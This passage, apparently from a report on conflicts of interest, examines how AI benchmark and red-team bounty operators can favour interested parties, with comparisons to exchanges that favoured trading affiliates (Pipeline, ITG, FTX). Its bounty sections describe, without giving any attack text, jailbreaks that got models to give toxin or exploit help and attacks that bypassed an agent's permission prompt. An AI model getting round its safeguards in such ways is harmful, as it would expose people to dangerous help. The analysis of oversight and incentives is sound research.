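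A competitor's model provides the missing control. If a Google model that has seen neither group does 40 points worse on the visible problems, and OpenAI's model does only 30 points worse, this suggests that access was worth about 10 points. Subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes the effect of the difference in difficulty. This need not reduce precision, because models tend to solve the same problems. If the correlation between two similarly strong models' results is 0.5, the difference between their gaps has about the same margin of error as one model's gap alone. Epoch's three posts give the split only for OpenAI's models, although the first also covers a Google model and one from xAI. Epoch could publish the competitors' splits without revealing any questions.

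### How large an advantage the comparison could detect

A test has 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of a significant result, when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. That is 21 points on Tiers 1–3 and about 40 on Tier 4. A true advantage of 10 points on Tiers 1–3 would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

FrontierMath's held-out problems can therefore expose wholesale memorisation but would probably not reveal a modest benefit. One would expect a modest benefit if a developer kept its promise not to train on the problems but used them to choose between versions of a model. Even a 5-point advantage could change which model comes first. GPT-5 Pro set its Tier 4 record by solving one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

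More held-out problems would make an advantage easier to detect, but the number needed rises quickly as the advantage gets smaller. With two equal groups and a model that solves about half of each, detecting a 10-point advantage with 80% power takes about 390 problems per group, and detecting a 5-point advantage takes nearly 1,600. FrontierMath had 350 problems in total, and Epoch has described the cost of writing them as substantial. For tests this expensive, preventing exclusive access is easier than detecting its effects.

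The comparison also stops working when a model solves nearly every problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98% on Tier 4, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version. With at most one failure in either group, there is no gap to analyse. But such a score means the model solved nearly all the held-out problems too, so its score can't come mainly from having the answers.

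### Errors in the answer key

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. On 12 June it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. The corrected benchmark has 338 problems, 12 of them public.

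*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The faulty problems had therefore lowered this score by several times the 10-point gap between visible and held-out problems on Tiers 1–3.

The errors also weaken the earlier comparisons. A model that solves a faulty problem correctly gets no credit, so a group of problems with more errors could look harder than the other group. That might explain the odd results on Tier 4, where 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. The comparison would be worth repeating on the corrected problems with any older model that still fails many of them.

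Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of FrontierMath's errors, which remained in the test for about a year and a half. If the test had been public, mathematicians would have worked through it, and some would have complained about wrong answers. Of the companies whose models were tested, only OpenAI could look for the errors, because it had most of the solutions. It could have learned which of its models' failures were really faults in the test, though there is no evidence that it did.

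Errors in the answer key can help show whether a model was trained on it. A model that has memorised the key will repeat its errors, while one that works out the answers itself almost never will, particularly when the answer is a large number. Epoch could check its records for problems whose official answer was wrong and count how often each model gave that same wrong answer. A high count for OpenAI's models on the visible problems, with none on the held-out ones, would be far stronger evidence of training on the key than a 10-point gap. A count of zero across dozens of problems would be strong evidence against it.

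### Epoch's present terms

Epoch now states on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. This is much better than the footnote of December 2024. The most useful disclosures are still in its posts about new models, where it has given the number of visible and held-out problems and the score on each set. Readers can use these figures to check for an advantage, as above, which they can't do with a general statement about funding.

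xAI, another of Epoch's clients, paid it to test Grok 4 in July 2025 and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and said that it publishes "all results regardless of performance". Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, with 8 of the 48 problems affected by connection errors, and Epoch published the score. One embarrassing result for a paying customer doesn't prove that Epoch is always impartial, but it is better evidence than a promise of independence.

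One of Epoch AI's newer benchmarks, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains problems that nobody has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. Epoch sells access to programs that check proposed solutions. According to its *FrontierMath* page for these problems, it will grant this access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". This policy would have ruled out the original arrangement with OpenAI, but the fee could still put off a small laboratory.

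Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes another test, made up of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so this test has no secret answer key either. But in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 problems. Epoch notes that published solutions may end up in the training data of later models. If they do, a later model could get credit for repeating OpenAI's work, and its score wouldn't be comparable with those from before October.

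### Practice on ARC-AGI's public tasks

OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3 set off a second dispute, this time over ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. ARC Prize, whose founders also run an AI company, reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on the test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training tasks. Critics objected that most of the models on the chart hadn't been trained this way, so the comparison exaggerated o3's lead.

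Unlike in the FrontierMath case, anyone could download the training tasks, which ARC Prize publishes for developers to train on. The score was based on different puzzles, which OpenAI was not supposed to have seen. Training on the public tasks therefore involved neither contamination nor privileged access. It does affect what the score means, because the test is supposed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, and training can teach a model how the puzzles work and what kinds of rule to look for.

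Nobody measured how much training on ARC-AGI data helped o3. ARC Prize said in December 2024 that it hadn't tested a version without that training. In April 2025, it tested the public release, which scored 53% at a medium setting, down from 75.7% in December. OpenAI said this version was smaller than the December one and had not been trained on ARC-AGI data, so either difference or both could explain the drop. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to submit two versions that differed only in that training.

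### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. A model plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and goal itself. It sends its moves one at a time, so the result depends heavily on what the surrounding software, or *harness*, lets it remember between moves.

OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with two extra features. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material when the record became too long. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

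GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% with the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. As the headline indicates, OpenAI's settings also put the model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so the choice of harness affected which model ranked higher. ARC Prize replied that it used a standard setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

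Two months later, ARC Prize decided to publish scores from both its standard harness and the provider adapter. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long records.

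| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns used the same model and hidden games, so the choice of harness matters a great deal. The 99.9% was the best result from six levels, but choosing the best made little difference because Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level with the adapter. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for declaring an era of artificial general intelligence based on that score. ARC Prize had published both figures on the day of the launch and said that it was not claiming the model was AGI.

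In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score also came from the adapted setup. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model scored about 30 points lower on the standard setup, at 70.3%.

Both scores are valid, but the adapted score is the better guide for customers who use OpenAI's own tools, because they will get the retained reasoning and the compaction. Researchers who want to compare models under identical conditions need the standard score. A reader of OpenAI's announcement could easily have made the mistake of comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score.

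ARC Prize has protected readers against this by labelling every result and publishing its testing code, so outsiders can see what the adapter does. An operator might still build a careful adapter for one developer and leave another with the standard harness. That would be preferential treatment of the kind the critics alleged at Arena, even if no test question leaked.

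## Red-team bounties run or funded by interested parties

ARC Prize could publish its testing code without revealing any answers, but a red-team bounty operator can't be as open because it collects working attacks on products in use. The operator learns of flaws before the public does, decides which reports count, sets the payment and controls when anyone may publish. Outsiders can see and question a surprising leaderboard rank, but often only the operator and the finder know that a report was rejected.

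### From submission to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin, and sends it to a bounty operator. The report goes through five steps, and each gives the operator an opportunity for self-dealing:

1. The operator reads the report. It could use the attack to improve a safety filter of its own.
2. The operator checks that the attack works. It could quietly repair the flaw first and then report that the attack fails.
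3. The operator looks for earlier reports of the same flaw, because usually only the first finder gets paid. The researcher can't see those reports and has to take the operator's word that one exists.
4. The operator rates the severity and sets the payment. It could downgrade an embarrassing flaw in its own product or in a customer's.
5. The operator decides when the researcher may publish. It could delay until after a product launch.

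Even an apparently objective rule leaves the operator some discretion. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, accepts certain attacks on AI agents only if they work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). If an attack works 60% of the time and the operator tries it ten times, there is about a 17% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times. An operator that ran two sets of ten attempts and kept the worse one, the reverse of best-of-N selection, could reject the attack about 30% of the time.

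In ordinary software bounties, two organisations divide the work. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff at the bounty platform HackerOne first validate reports about GitLab's software. GitLab then approves the awards and discloses each flaw 90 days after repairing it. Appeals are less independent, because GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* tells support staff to send a dissatisfied finder back to the HackerOne thread where the decision was made.

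### The HackerOne insider

The best-documented abuse of a bounty operator's powers took place at HackerOne in 2022. A new employee who sorted incoming reports for many customers had access to those reports from 4 April to 23 June. During that time, the employee copied flaws that outside researchers had reported, sent them to the affected companies under the name "rzlr", and asked for bounties. The employee contacted seven customers, according to TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*.

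The software company Sage told The Stack that rzlr had approached it on 9 May. Sage insisted that rzlr report the flaw through HackerOne. The report duplicated an older one, and Sage paid nothing. HackerOne began investigating only on 22 June, when a customer complained of intimidating messages about a flaw that had already been reported. Researchers often find the same flaw independently, but this customer doubted that it was a coincidence.

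HackerOne then searched its access logs and found that a single employee had opened every report that customers suspected rzlr of copying. Security Affairs' *Unfaithful HackerOne employee steals bug reports to claim additional bounties* reports that the employee had also set up a fake researcher account that had received a handful of bounties, and that payment companies helped HackerOne trace the money. HackerOne identified the suspect within 11 hours of the complaint, cut off the employee's access within 24 hours and fired the employee on 30 June. It said it had found no case in which a copied report affected the original finder's payment.

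Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* quotes HackerOne's plans to add staff to watch for insider threats, use software to flag unusual access, and simulate insider attacks. HackerOne also improved its logging and separated its data so that one person could expose less of it. It considered stricter hiring checks because its background, criminal and reference checks had not screened the employee out.

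These controls limit the damage, but someone still has to read the reports. When a critic objected that too many employees could see them, HackerOne's chief technology officer, Alex Rice, replied that this access was "central to the individual's daily job responsibilities".

The employee acted against HackerOne's interests, so the case is insider theft rather than self-dealing by the operator. It still shows how valuable early access to reports can be, and how much detecting the theft depended on luck. The employee had to contact the victims to get paid, and one of them complained. A company that used the same reports to improve its own product would have no reason to contact anyone. Its logs might show staff opening the reports, but the company would control those logs.

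### Bounties that labs run on their own models

An AI developer that runs a bounty on its own model has a conflict of interest much like that of an operator whose own model competes on its platform, because it gains if the model looks safe. But it also gains from finding real flaws, which it can fix before a criminal uses them. The conflict therefore affects what the developer says about the results more than whether it wants good attacks.

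OpenAI's biology bounties pay for a *universal jailbreak*, a single prompt that gets a model past its safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first vetted participant whose prompt got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions. The April 2026 version for GPT-5.5 had five questions. Three months later, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward to $50,000.

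OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to sign a confidentiality agreement covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Keeping the prompts and completions secret makes sense because they could help someone build a weapon, but there is less reason to keep communications secret. The agreement prevents participants from revealing that OpenAI rejected an attack, took months to fix a flaw, or paid very little for a partial success, which it rewards at its discretion. There is no documented case of OpenAI abusing this power, but the agreement would make abuse very hard to document.

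A bounty that counts only prompts that answer every question can also miss serious failures. Suppose a prompt gets a dangerous answer to each question 90% of the time, independently. On a single run, it would pass a five-question test 59% of the time and a ten-question test 35% of the time. A prompt that reliably answered four out of five questions would never qualify, although it might be nearly as useful to an attacker. Labs defend their models by saying that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, but this can be true of a model with serious failures. In June 2026, Anthropic defended Claude Fable 5's safeguards by pointing out that no tester had found one, though it also said that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

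Anthropic's and OpenAI's public bounties both exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's covers flaws in its code and infrastructure, and its May 2026 terms are less restrictive than OpenAI's biology terms. Anthropic decides "at our sole discretion" whether a flaw exists, and asks finders not to discuss it until they receive written confirmation. But it supports their right to publish afterwards and lets them report similar flaws to other companies at any time. The policy gives Anthropic three business days to acknowledge a report but sets no deadline for the confirmation.

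The same terms use "duplicate" broadly. Anthropic was working on a general fix for attacks that bypassed the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for many variants of one problem, but someone who found a method nobody had reported before could get nothing for it.

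OpenAI has controlled when flaws found through its bounties are published since it opened the first one. Fortune (2023) reported that the bounty's rules required participants to keep flaws confidential until the company authorised their release. Like many software companies, OpenAI also publishes the advisories about its own products, under its policy on CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

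The size of a reward affects how many skilled people take part, so a lab that wanted few successful attacks could offer a small one. The maximum payout in OpenAI's general bug bounty is more than three times the biology reward (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

A dispute in June 2026 showed that a severity rating can have large consequences. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on the model and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

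According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could do the same and classed the jailbreak as minor. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic was judging a flaw in its own product while the product was off the market, so it had an obvious reason to call the flaw minor. Its rating had some outside support. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Amazon, whose researchers documented the flaw, had interests on both sides because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also develops competing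 models.

Anthropic then drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The draft adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

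On the last question, Anthropic gives the full score to a public technique and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. An operator can therefore lower a flaw's rating by requiring secrecy. The scoring is reasonable if the rating measures immediate danger, since criminals can't use a method they don't know. It would be misleading as a measure of how well the safeguards work, because the flaw is the same whether or not the finder has signed an agreement.

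The draft lets reviewers raise the calculated rating but not lower it, which usefully stops a lab from overruling an embarrassing result. However, the lab could still give low scores on the four questions.

### Hosts that sell defences or testing

Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosts public contests in which people attack AI models and also sells a filter that protects models from such attacks. In October 2026 it relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A 2025 contest drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded.

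The attacks collected in a contest are extremely useful to anyone who builds filters, and Gray Swan could use them before releasing them to others. Unlike a lab, Gray Swan also benefits when every model fails, because the result is good advertising for the protection it sells. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined the board of OpenAI, a contestant, in August 2024. These conflicts are on the public record, but there is no documented case of Gray Swan withholding attacks, exaggerating failures or favouring OpenAI.

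In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download, through a contest on Kaggle, which is owned by its competitor Google and also hosts model leaderboards. The judges came from OpenAI and other labs, so OpenAI had a say in which flaws in its own model counted. Google could in principle have looked at the submissions early, but it would have gained little, since it could look for flaws in the model on its own and OpenAI had promised to publish a dataset of confirmed findings. There is no evidence that either company misused its position.

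Bounty platforms have also begun to compete with the people who use them. In early 2026 HackerOne introduced a service in which AI agents test customers' systems alongside human specialists. A few months earlier, its competitor Bugcrowd had bought Mayhem Security, which makes automated testing software. Some researchers asked whether HackerOne had trained its agents on their reports. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, replied that the company did not train generative AI on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data.

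That promise covers training but not duplicate reports. If a platform's agent and a human researcher report the same flaw in the same week, the platform decides who was first. No public case shows a platform using this power to take credit from a researcher. A platform could make such disputes easier to settle by publishing a daily hash of its agents' findings, which would let it prove later what they had found and when.

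### Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

A 2024 dispute about Gray Swan concerned SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had helped found the company, and the center's lobbying arm had helped draft the bill. Pirate Wires (2024) reported on 19 July, three days after Gray Swan's public launch, that the company's tools seemed well suited to supplying the auditing data the bill would require. If so, Hendrycks was promoting a law that could bring his own company customers.

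Six days later Gray Swan (2024) replied that it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which was sympathetic to the bill, valued the shares he gave away at about $20 million. California's governor vetoed the bill in September (Fortune, 2024).

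The stake and the lobbying were both real, so Hendrycks had at least a potential conflict of interest. Its seriousness depended on whether Gray Swan would ever sell what the bill required, and the company denied that it would. Nothing published shows that he shaped the bill to benefit Gray Swan. Giving up the shares removed his financial motive within a week, which no disclosure rule could have done. Few founders would give up their shares voluntarily, though, and an unpaid adviser can still want a company to succeed.

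### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

In March 2026 OpenAI, which already ran its own bounties, agreed to buy Promptfoo, a company that makes red-team tools. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported that the price was undisclosed. Promptfoo's software automatically attacks a customer's AI application and reports which attacks worked. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on Promptfoo's tools, and that it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents.

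Sacra notes that Promptfoo also works with models from Anthropic, Google and other OpenAI competitors. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo therefore gives it control of a tool that businesses may use when choosing between its models and its rivals'. OpenAI could add attacks that work especially well on Claude, or train its own models to resist new attacks before releasing those attacks to Promptfoo's users.

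There is no evidence that OpenAI has done either, and favouritism in the free version would be fairly easy to detect. The code is public and the core tests run on the customer's own computer, so a competitor could inspect and repeat them. OpenAI has promised to continue the open-source project. If it began to favour its own models in that project, the licence would let others copy the code and maintain their own version. Features that exist only inside Frontier would not have this protection.

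### The argument for active vendors

The main argument for these arrangements is that only an active vendor has the skill and data to run a good bounty. Attack methods change within weeks, and someone who has never broken a model may miss a clever attack or pay for a worthless one. Data from real attacks also improves defences quickly. Anthropic had a new filter ready less than three weeks after the government acted on Amazon's report.

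This is a good argument for letting vendors run bounties, but it does little to justify letting them keep the results private. Gray Swan could judge attacks just as skilfully if it had to share them with every filter maker on the same day, after the affected labs had fixed their models. But it would lose part of its reward for hosting the contest and might ask the labs for higher fees.

Public bodies can do some of this red-teaming too. CAISI, which sells neither models nor filters, tested Fable 5's safeguards. But public bodies need the labs' cooperation to test models before release, and they would struggle to attract thousands of attackers without prize money.

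## Financial exchanges with trading affiliates

Financial regulators have dealt with this kind of conflict for decades. Some exchanges have a *trading affiliate*, a firm that trades on the exchange and is under common control with it, much as some AI test operators have a house entry. Regulators can demand an exchange's emails, code and trading records, so their published cases give more detail about how an operator used its powers than outsiders usually get about AI tests. The three main cases below, Pipeline, ITG and FTX, all ended in penalties. They show what an operator can do for its affiliate, but not how often exchanges do it.

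### Pipeline's hidden subsidiary

In September 2004, Pipeline Trading Systems opened a dark pool in New York, a private stock market that hides its customers' orders. Large investors use dark pools because news of a big order moves the price. If other traders learn that a pension fund wants 500,000 shares, they can buy the stock first and sell it to the fund for more. Pipeline promised its customers "a refuge from predators and front runners".

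The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that Pipeline's customers were mostly trading with Pipeline's own subsidiary. According to its settlement order, *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), the subsidiary took part in 97.5% of the trading in the first four months, 87% in 2005 and about 80% overall to the end of 2009. Pipeline renamed the subsidiary Aurora Technology Partners in 2005, after the research director advised that the name "should sound like a technology firm, consulting or software".

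When a customer placed an order, a box with the stock's symbol turned orange on every other customer's screen. The color did not show whether the order was to buy or sell. The affiliate tried to guess which, partly by placing test orders. If it thought a customer was buying, it bought the stock on other markets and then sold it to that customer.

Pipeline gave the affiliate six advantages:

- It knew the formula that Pipeline used to judge whether customers were getting good prices.
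- It received the orange lights as a data feed, which let it build a history of every stock. Pipeline refused this feed to at least one other trading firm, for fear that the firm would exploit customers.
- It continued to receive price data about the orders after Pipeline had stopped sending this to almost everyone else.
- It had a say in the minimum order sizes.
- It knew the exact range of a random delay that Pipeline had added to confuse predators.
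- It had internal documents about the software behind the lights.

The affiliate's say in minimum order sizes was valuable. A high minimum protects customers because anyone who places a test order has to risk a large sum. At $20 a share, a trader risks $2 million with a minimum of 100,000 shares, but only $500,000 with a minimum of 25,000. Pipeline often kept the minimum lower than its published criteria required, partly to reduce the affiliate's risk. Its president, Fred Federspiel, wrote that he didn't want "to draw too much attention" to the changes.

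The price formula was also useful because it could rate a trade as fair after the price had moved against the customer. Pipeline compared the price of each trade with the stock's average market price from ten minutes before the trade to ten minutes after it. Suppose a stock costs $20.00 when a fund places its order. The affiliate buys elsewhere, and the price rises to $20.10 within five minutes. Ten minutes after that, the affiliate sells to the fund at $20.10. If the price stays at that level, the average is also $20.10 and the formula rates the trade as fair, although the fund paid ten cents more per share than the price when it placed its order. The SEC found that prices moved further against customers who traded with the affiliate than against customers who traded with each other, but said other factors may have caused much of the difference.

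Pipeline's managers recognised the conflict and designed a bonus to reduce it. They based each affiliate trader's bonus on the sum of the trading profit, a reward for giving customers good prices, and 0.7 cents a share. Let *c* be the price at which the affiliate bought a share elsewhere, *p* the price it charged the customer, and *V* the 20-minute average. For each share, the sum is

(p − c) + (V − p) + $0.007 = V − c + $0.007

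With the bonus, the customer's price cancels out, so a trader gained nothing by overcharging. But the trader still gained by making *c* as low as possible, which left an incentive to trade ahead of customers by buying before the price rose.

Pipeline had told most customers in their contracts that unnamed affiliates might trade in the pool. In 2009 it also told them that affiliates "do not receive any preferential treatment in accessing the system". American rules required Pipeline to protect customers' trading information and to name any company involved in operating the pool. It did not name the affiliate to the SEC until March 2010, more than five years after the pool launched. The SEC did not explain in its order what prompted the investigation.

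According to the SEC's *Alternative Trading System Agrees to Settle Charges That It Failed to Disclose* (2011), Pipeline paid $1 million, and Federspiel and the chairman, Alfred Berkeley, paid $100,000 each, without admitting or denying the findings. Institutional Investor's *Pipeline Financial Chairman, CEO Exit* (2011) reported that both men resigned the following month. The fines totaled less than 4% of the $32.2 million the affiliate made from trading between 2008 and 2010, although the affiliate cost more to run than it earned over its whole life.

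### ITG's Project Omega

ITG, a New York brokerage, had run a dark pool called POSIT since 1987. ITG described itself as "agency-only", meaning that it traded for its customers and never for itself. In April 2010 it secretly started its own trading desk, Project Omega. The SEC (2015) published a detailed account of the desk, and ITG admitted the facts.

ITG set up an information barrier from the start. Its compliance department wrote in April and June 2010 that Omega must have no access to information about customers' orders. But the executive in charge of Omega continued to manage POSIT and the software that sent customers' orders to it. Omega's team had a separate office, but he had no desk there. The employee who was supposed to supervise Omega spent at least three-quarters of his time on his old job, improving the software that customers used.

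Omega's programmers connected to an internal feed of customers' open orders, which no other trader in the pool could see. The SEC explains their main strategy with an example:

1. Omega sees that another brokerage wants to buy a stock. The best buying price on the public market is $10.00 and the best selling price is $10.02.
2. Omega buys the stock on a public exchange for $10.00.
3. ITG's software sends the customer's order to POSIT.
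4. Omega sells the stock to the customer there for $10.02 and keeps two cents a share.

The last step works only if the customer's order accepts the full $10.02. Orders in POSIT could instead be set to trade halfway, at $10.01, so Omega's staff checked with colleagues that the brokerages it traded with had set their orders to accept $10.02. If a trade went through at $10.01, the executive sometimes had his team find out why.

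The executive misled the compliance department about this for months. In December 2010, ITG's chief executive needed material for a board presentation and sent two colleagues to ask how Omega worked. The executive admitted to them that he had used the order feed. ITG stopped the trading and reprimanded him, but let Omega restart within weeks under the same manager. Omega no longer had the feed, but it still had access to customers' identities. ITG closed Omega and dismissed the executive in July 2011.

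The SEC brought its case four years later. ITG gave up Omega's revenue of about $2.1 million, with interest, and paid an $18 million penalty, nearly nine times the revenue. The SEC said the penalty was its largest to date against an alternative trading system, the legal category that includes dark pools. Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, says a client's information led to one of the SEC's three actions against ITG but does not say which one.

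ITG's other dark-pool case shows that secret access didn't depend on having a trading desk. The SEC found that from 2010 ITG sent some clients, including high-frequency traders, daily lists of the 100 stocks with the most orders or trades in POSIT, and that until mid-2013 staff announced large trades to other desks over the office intercom. ITG paid a $12 million penalty in 2018 without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC.

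The SEC's complaint against Virtu Americas, part of the trading company that bought ITG in 2019, describes a similar weakness. As quoted by Constantine Cannon, the SEC alleged that Virtu's own traders could open a database of customers' trades with "widely known and frequently shared" usernames and passwords. Such access wouldn't prove that anyone misused the data, but it would mean that the company relied on little more than its employees' restraint to prevent misuse.

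### How FTX's code favoured Alameda

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened to the public in 2019. Its founder and majority owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a firm that traded on FTX from the beginning. The fullest agreed account is the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), in which both companies settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Alameda had three privileges that worked together.

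**Exemption from automatic liquidation.** FTX let customers trade with borrowed money. Its software sold a customer's position when their remaining money fell below a minimum percentage of the position's value. Suppose a trader with $100 holds a $1,000 position and the minimum is 3%. The software would sell the position after the price had dropped by about 7%, when the trader still had $28. Without the sale, a 15% drop would leave the trader $50 in debt, which the exchange might never recover.

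FTX's software never liquidated the account of Alameda, its trading affiliate. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), filed against FTX's engineering head, Nishad Singh, alleges that Singh and others wrote this exemption into the code in several overlapping ways. In August 2020 Singh added an alert to warn staff when Alameda's account was due for liquidation, so that Alameda could move money in. His colleague Gary Wang replied that the alert would probably never go off.

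Alameda's account also had a setting called "Allow Negative", which let Alameda withdraw coins even when its balance was below zero, in effect an unsecured loan. FTX set Alameda's borrowing limit at $65 billion, several times the roughly $15 billion that FTX said its platforms held in 2021. The withdrawn coins could come from the wallets where FTX kept customers' coins.

**Customers' deposits.** When FTX opened, it had no bank accounts for customers' money, so it told customers to wire dollars to Alameda's accounts, including some in the name of an Alameda subsidiary, North Dimension. FTX recorded each deposit on its internal ledger and showed the customer that balance on its website. The balance stayed the same even if Alameda spent the money.

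Some of these permissions had an ordinary purpose, but nobody limited Alameda's access to such purposes. For example, customers could deposit dollars and withdraw a digital coin worth a dollar. Alameda handled the conversion, so it needed access to FTX's wallets. The CFTC acknowledges in its complaint that Singh knew of business reasons for at least some of the access.

FTX's terms of service said that customers owned their digital assets and that FTX would not borrow them. In May 2022 Bankman-Fried told Congress that FTX's liquidation software was "safe, tested and conservative", without mentioning that Alameda was exempt from it. Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022) reports that, according to the SEC, he had also told investors that Alameda got no preferential treatment.

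Crypto prices fell sharply that spring, and lenders asked Alameda for their money back. Alameda paid them with customers' deposits, and by the middle of the year it owed FTX about $8 billion. FTX's managers moved the debt to another account, which Bankman-Fried later called "the weird Korean account", so that it no longer appeared under Alameda's name.

The fraud came to light after the news site CoinDesk reported on 2 November 2022, based on a leak, that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX stopped paying them on 8 November, and both companies filed for bankruptcy three days later. Alameda's unlimited withdrawals became public only in December.

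Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, puts the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order in June 2026, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. The companies agreed to pay $8.7 billion in restitution and give up $4 billion in gains, both to be settled through the bankruptcy.

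### Bans in Europe and disclosure in America

European law mostly uses structural bans. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets, has applied since 2018. Its Article 19(5) forbids the operator of a multilateral trading facility, a category that includes many dark pools, from filling customers' orders with its own money. The operator also may not act as the counterparty to both buyer and seller, even if it takes no risk. Article 76(5) of MiCA, the EU's law on crypto-assets, similarly forbids the operator of a crypto trading platform from trading there for its own account. Existing crypto companies had until July 2026 at the latest to get a licence under MiCA.

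Both articles name the operator but not its sister companies. This matters because Pipeline's affiliate, Project Omega and Alameda were all in legal entities separate from the operators. A regulator could argue that a subsidiary funded entirely by the operator, as Pipeline's was, is trading with the operator's money. That argument is harder to make about Alameda, which had the same majority owner as FTX but wasn't its subsidiary. Article 20(1) of MiFID II, which covers another type of venue used mainly to trade bonds and derivatives, avoids the problem by extending the ban to every company in the operator's group.

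| Rule | Operator's own trading | Affiliate's trading |
|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 19(5) | Banned | Not mentioned |
| MiFID II, Article 20(1) | Banned, with exceptions for some bonds and derivatives | Banned if in the same group |
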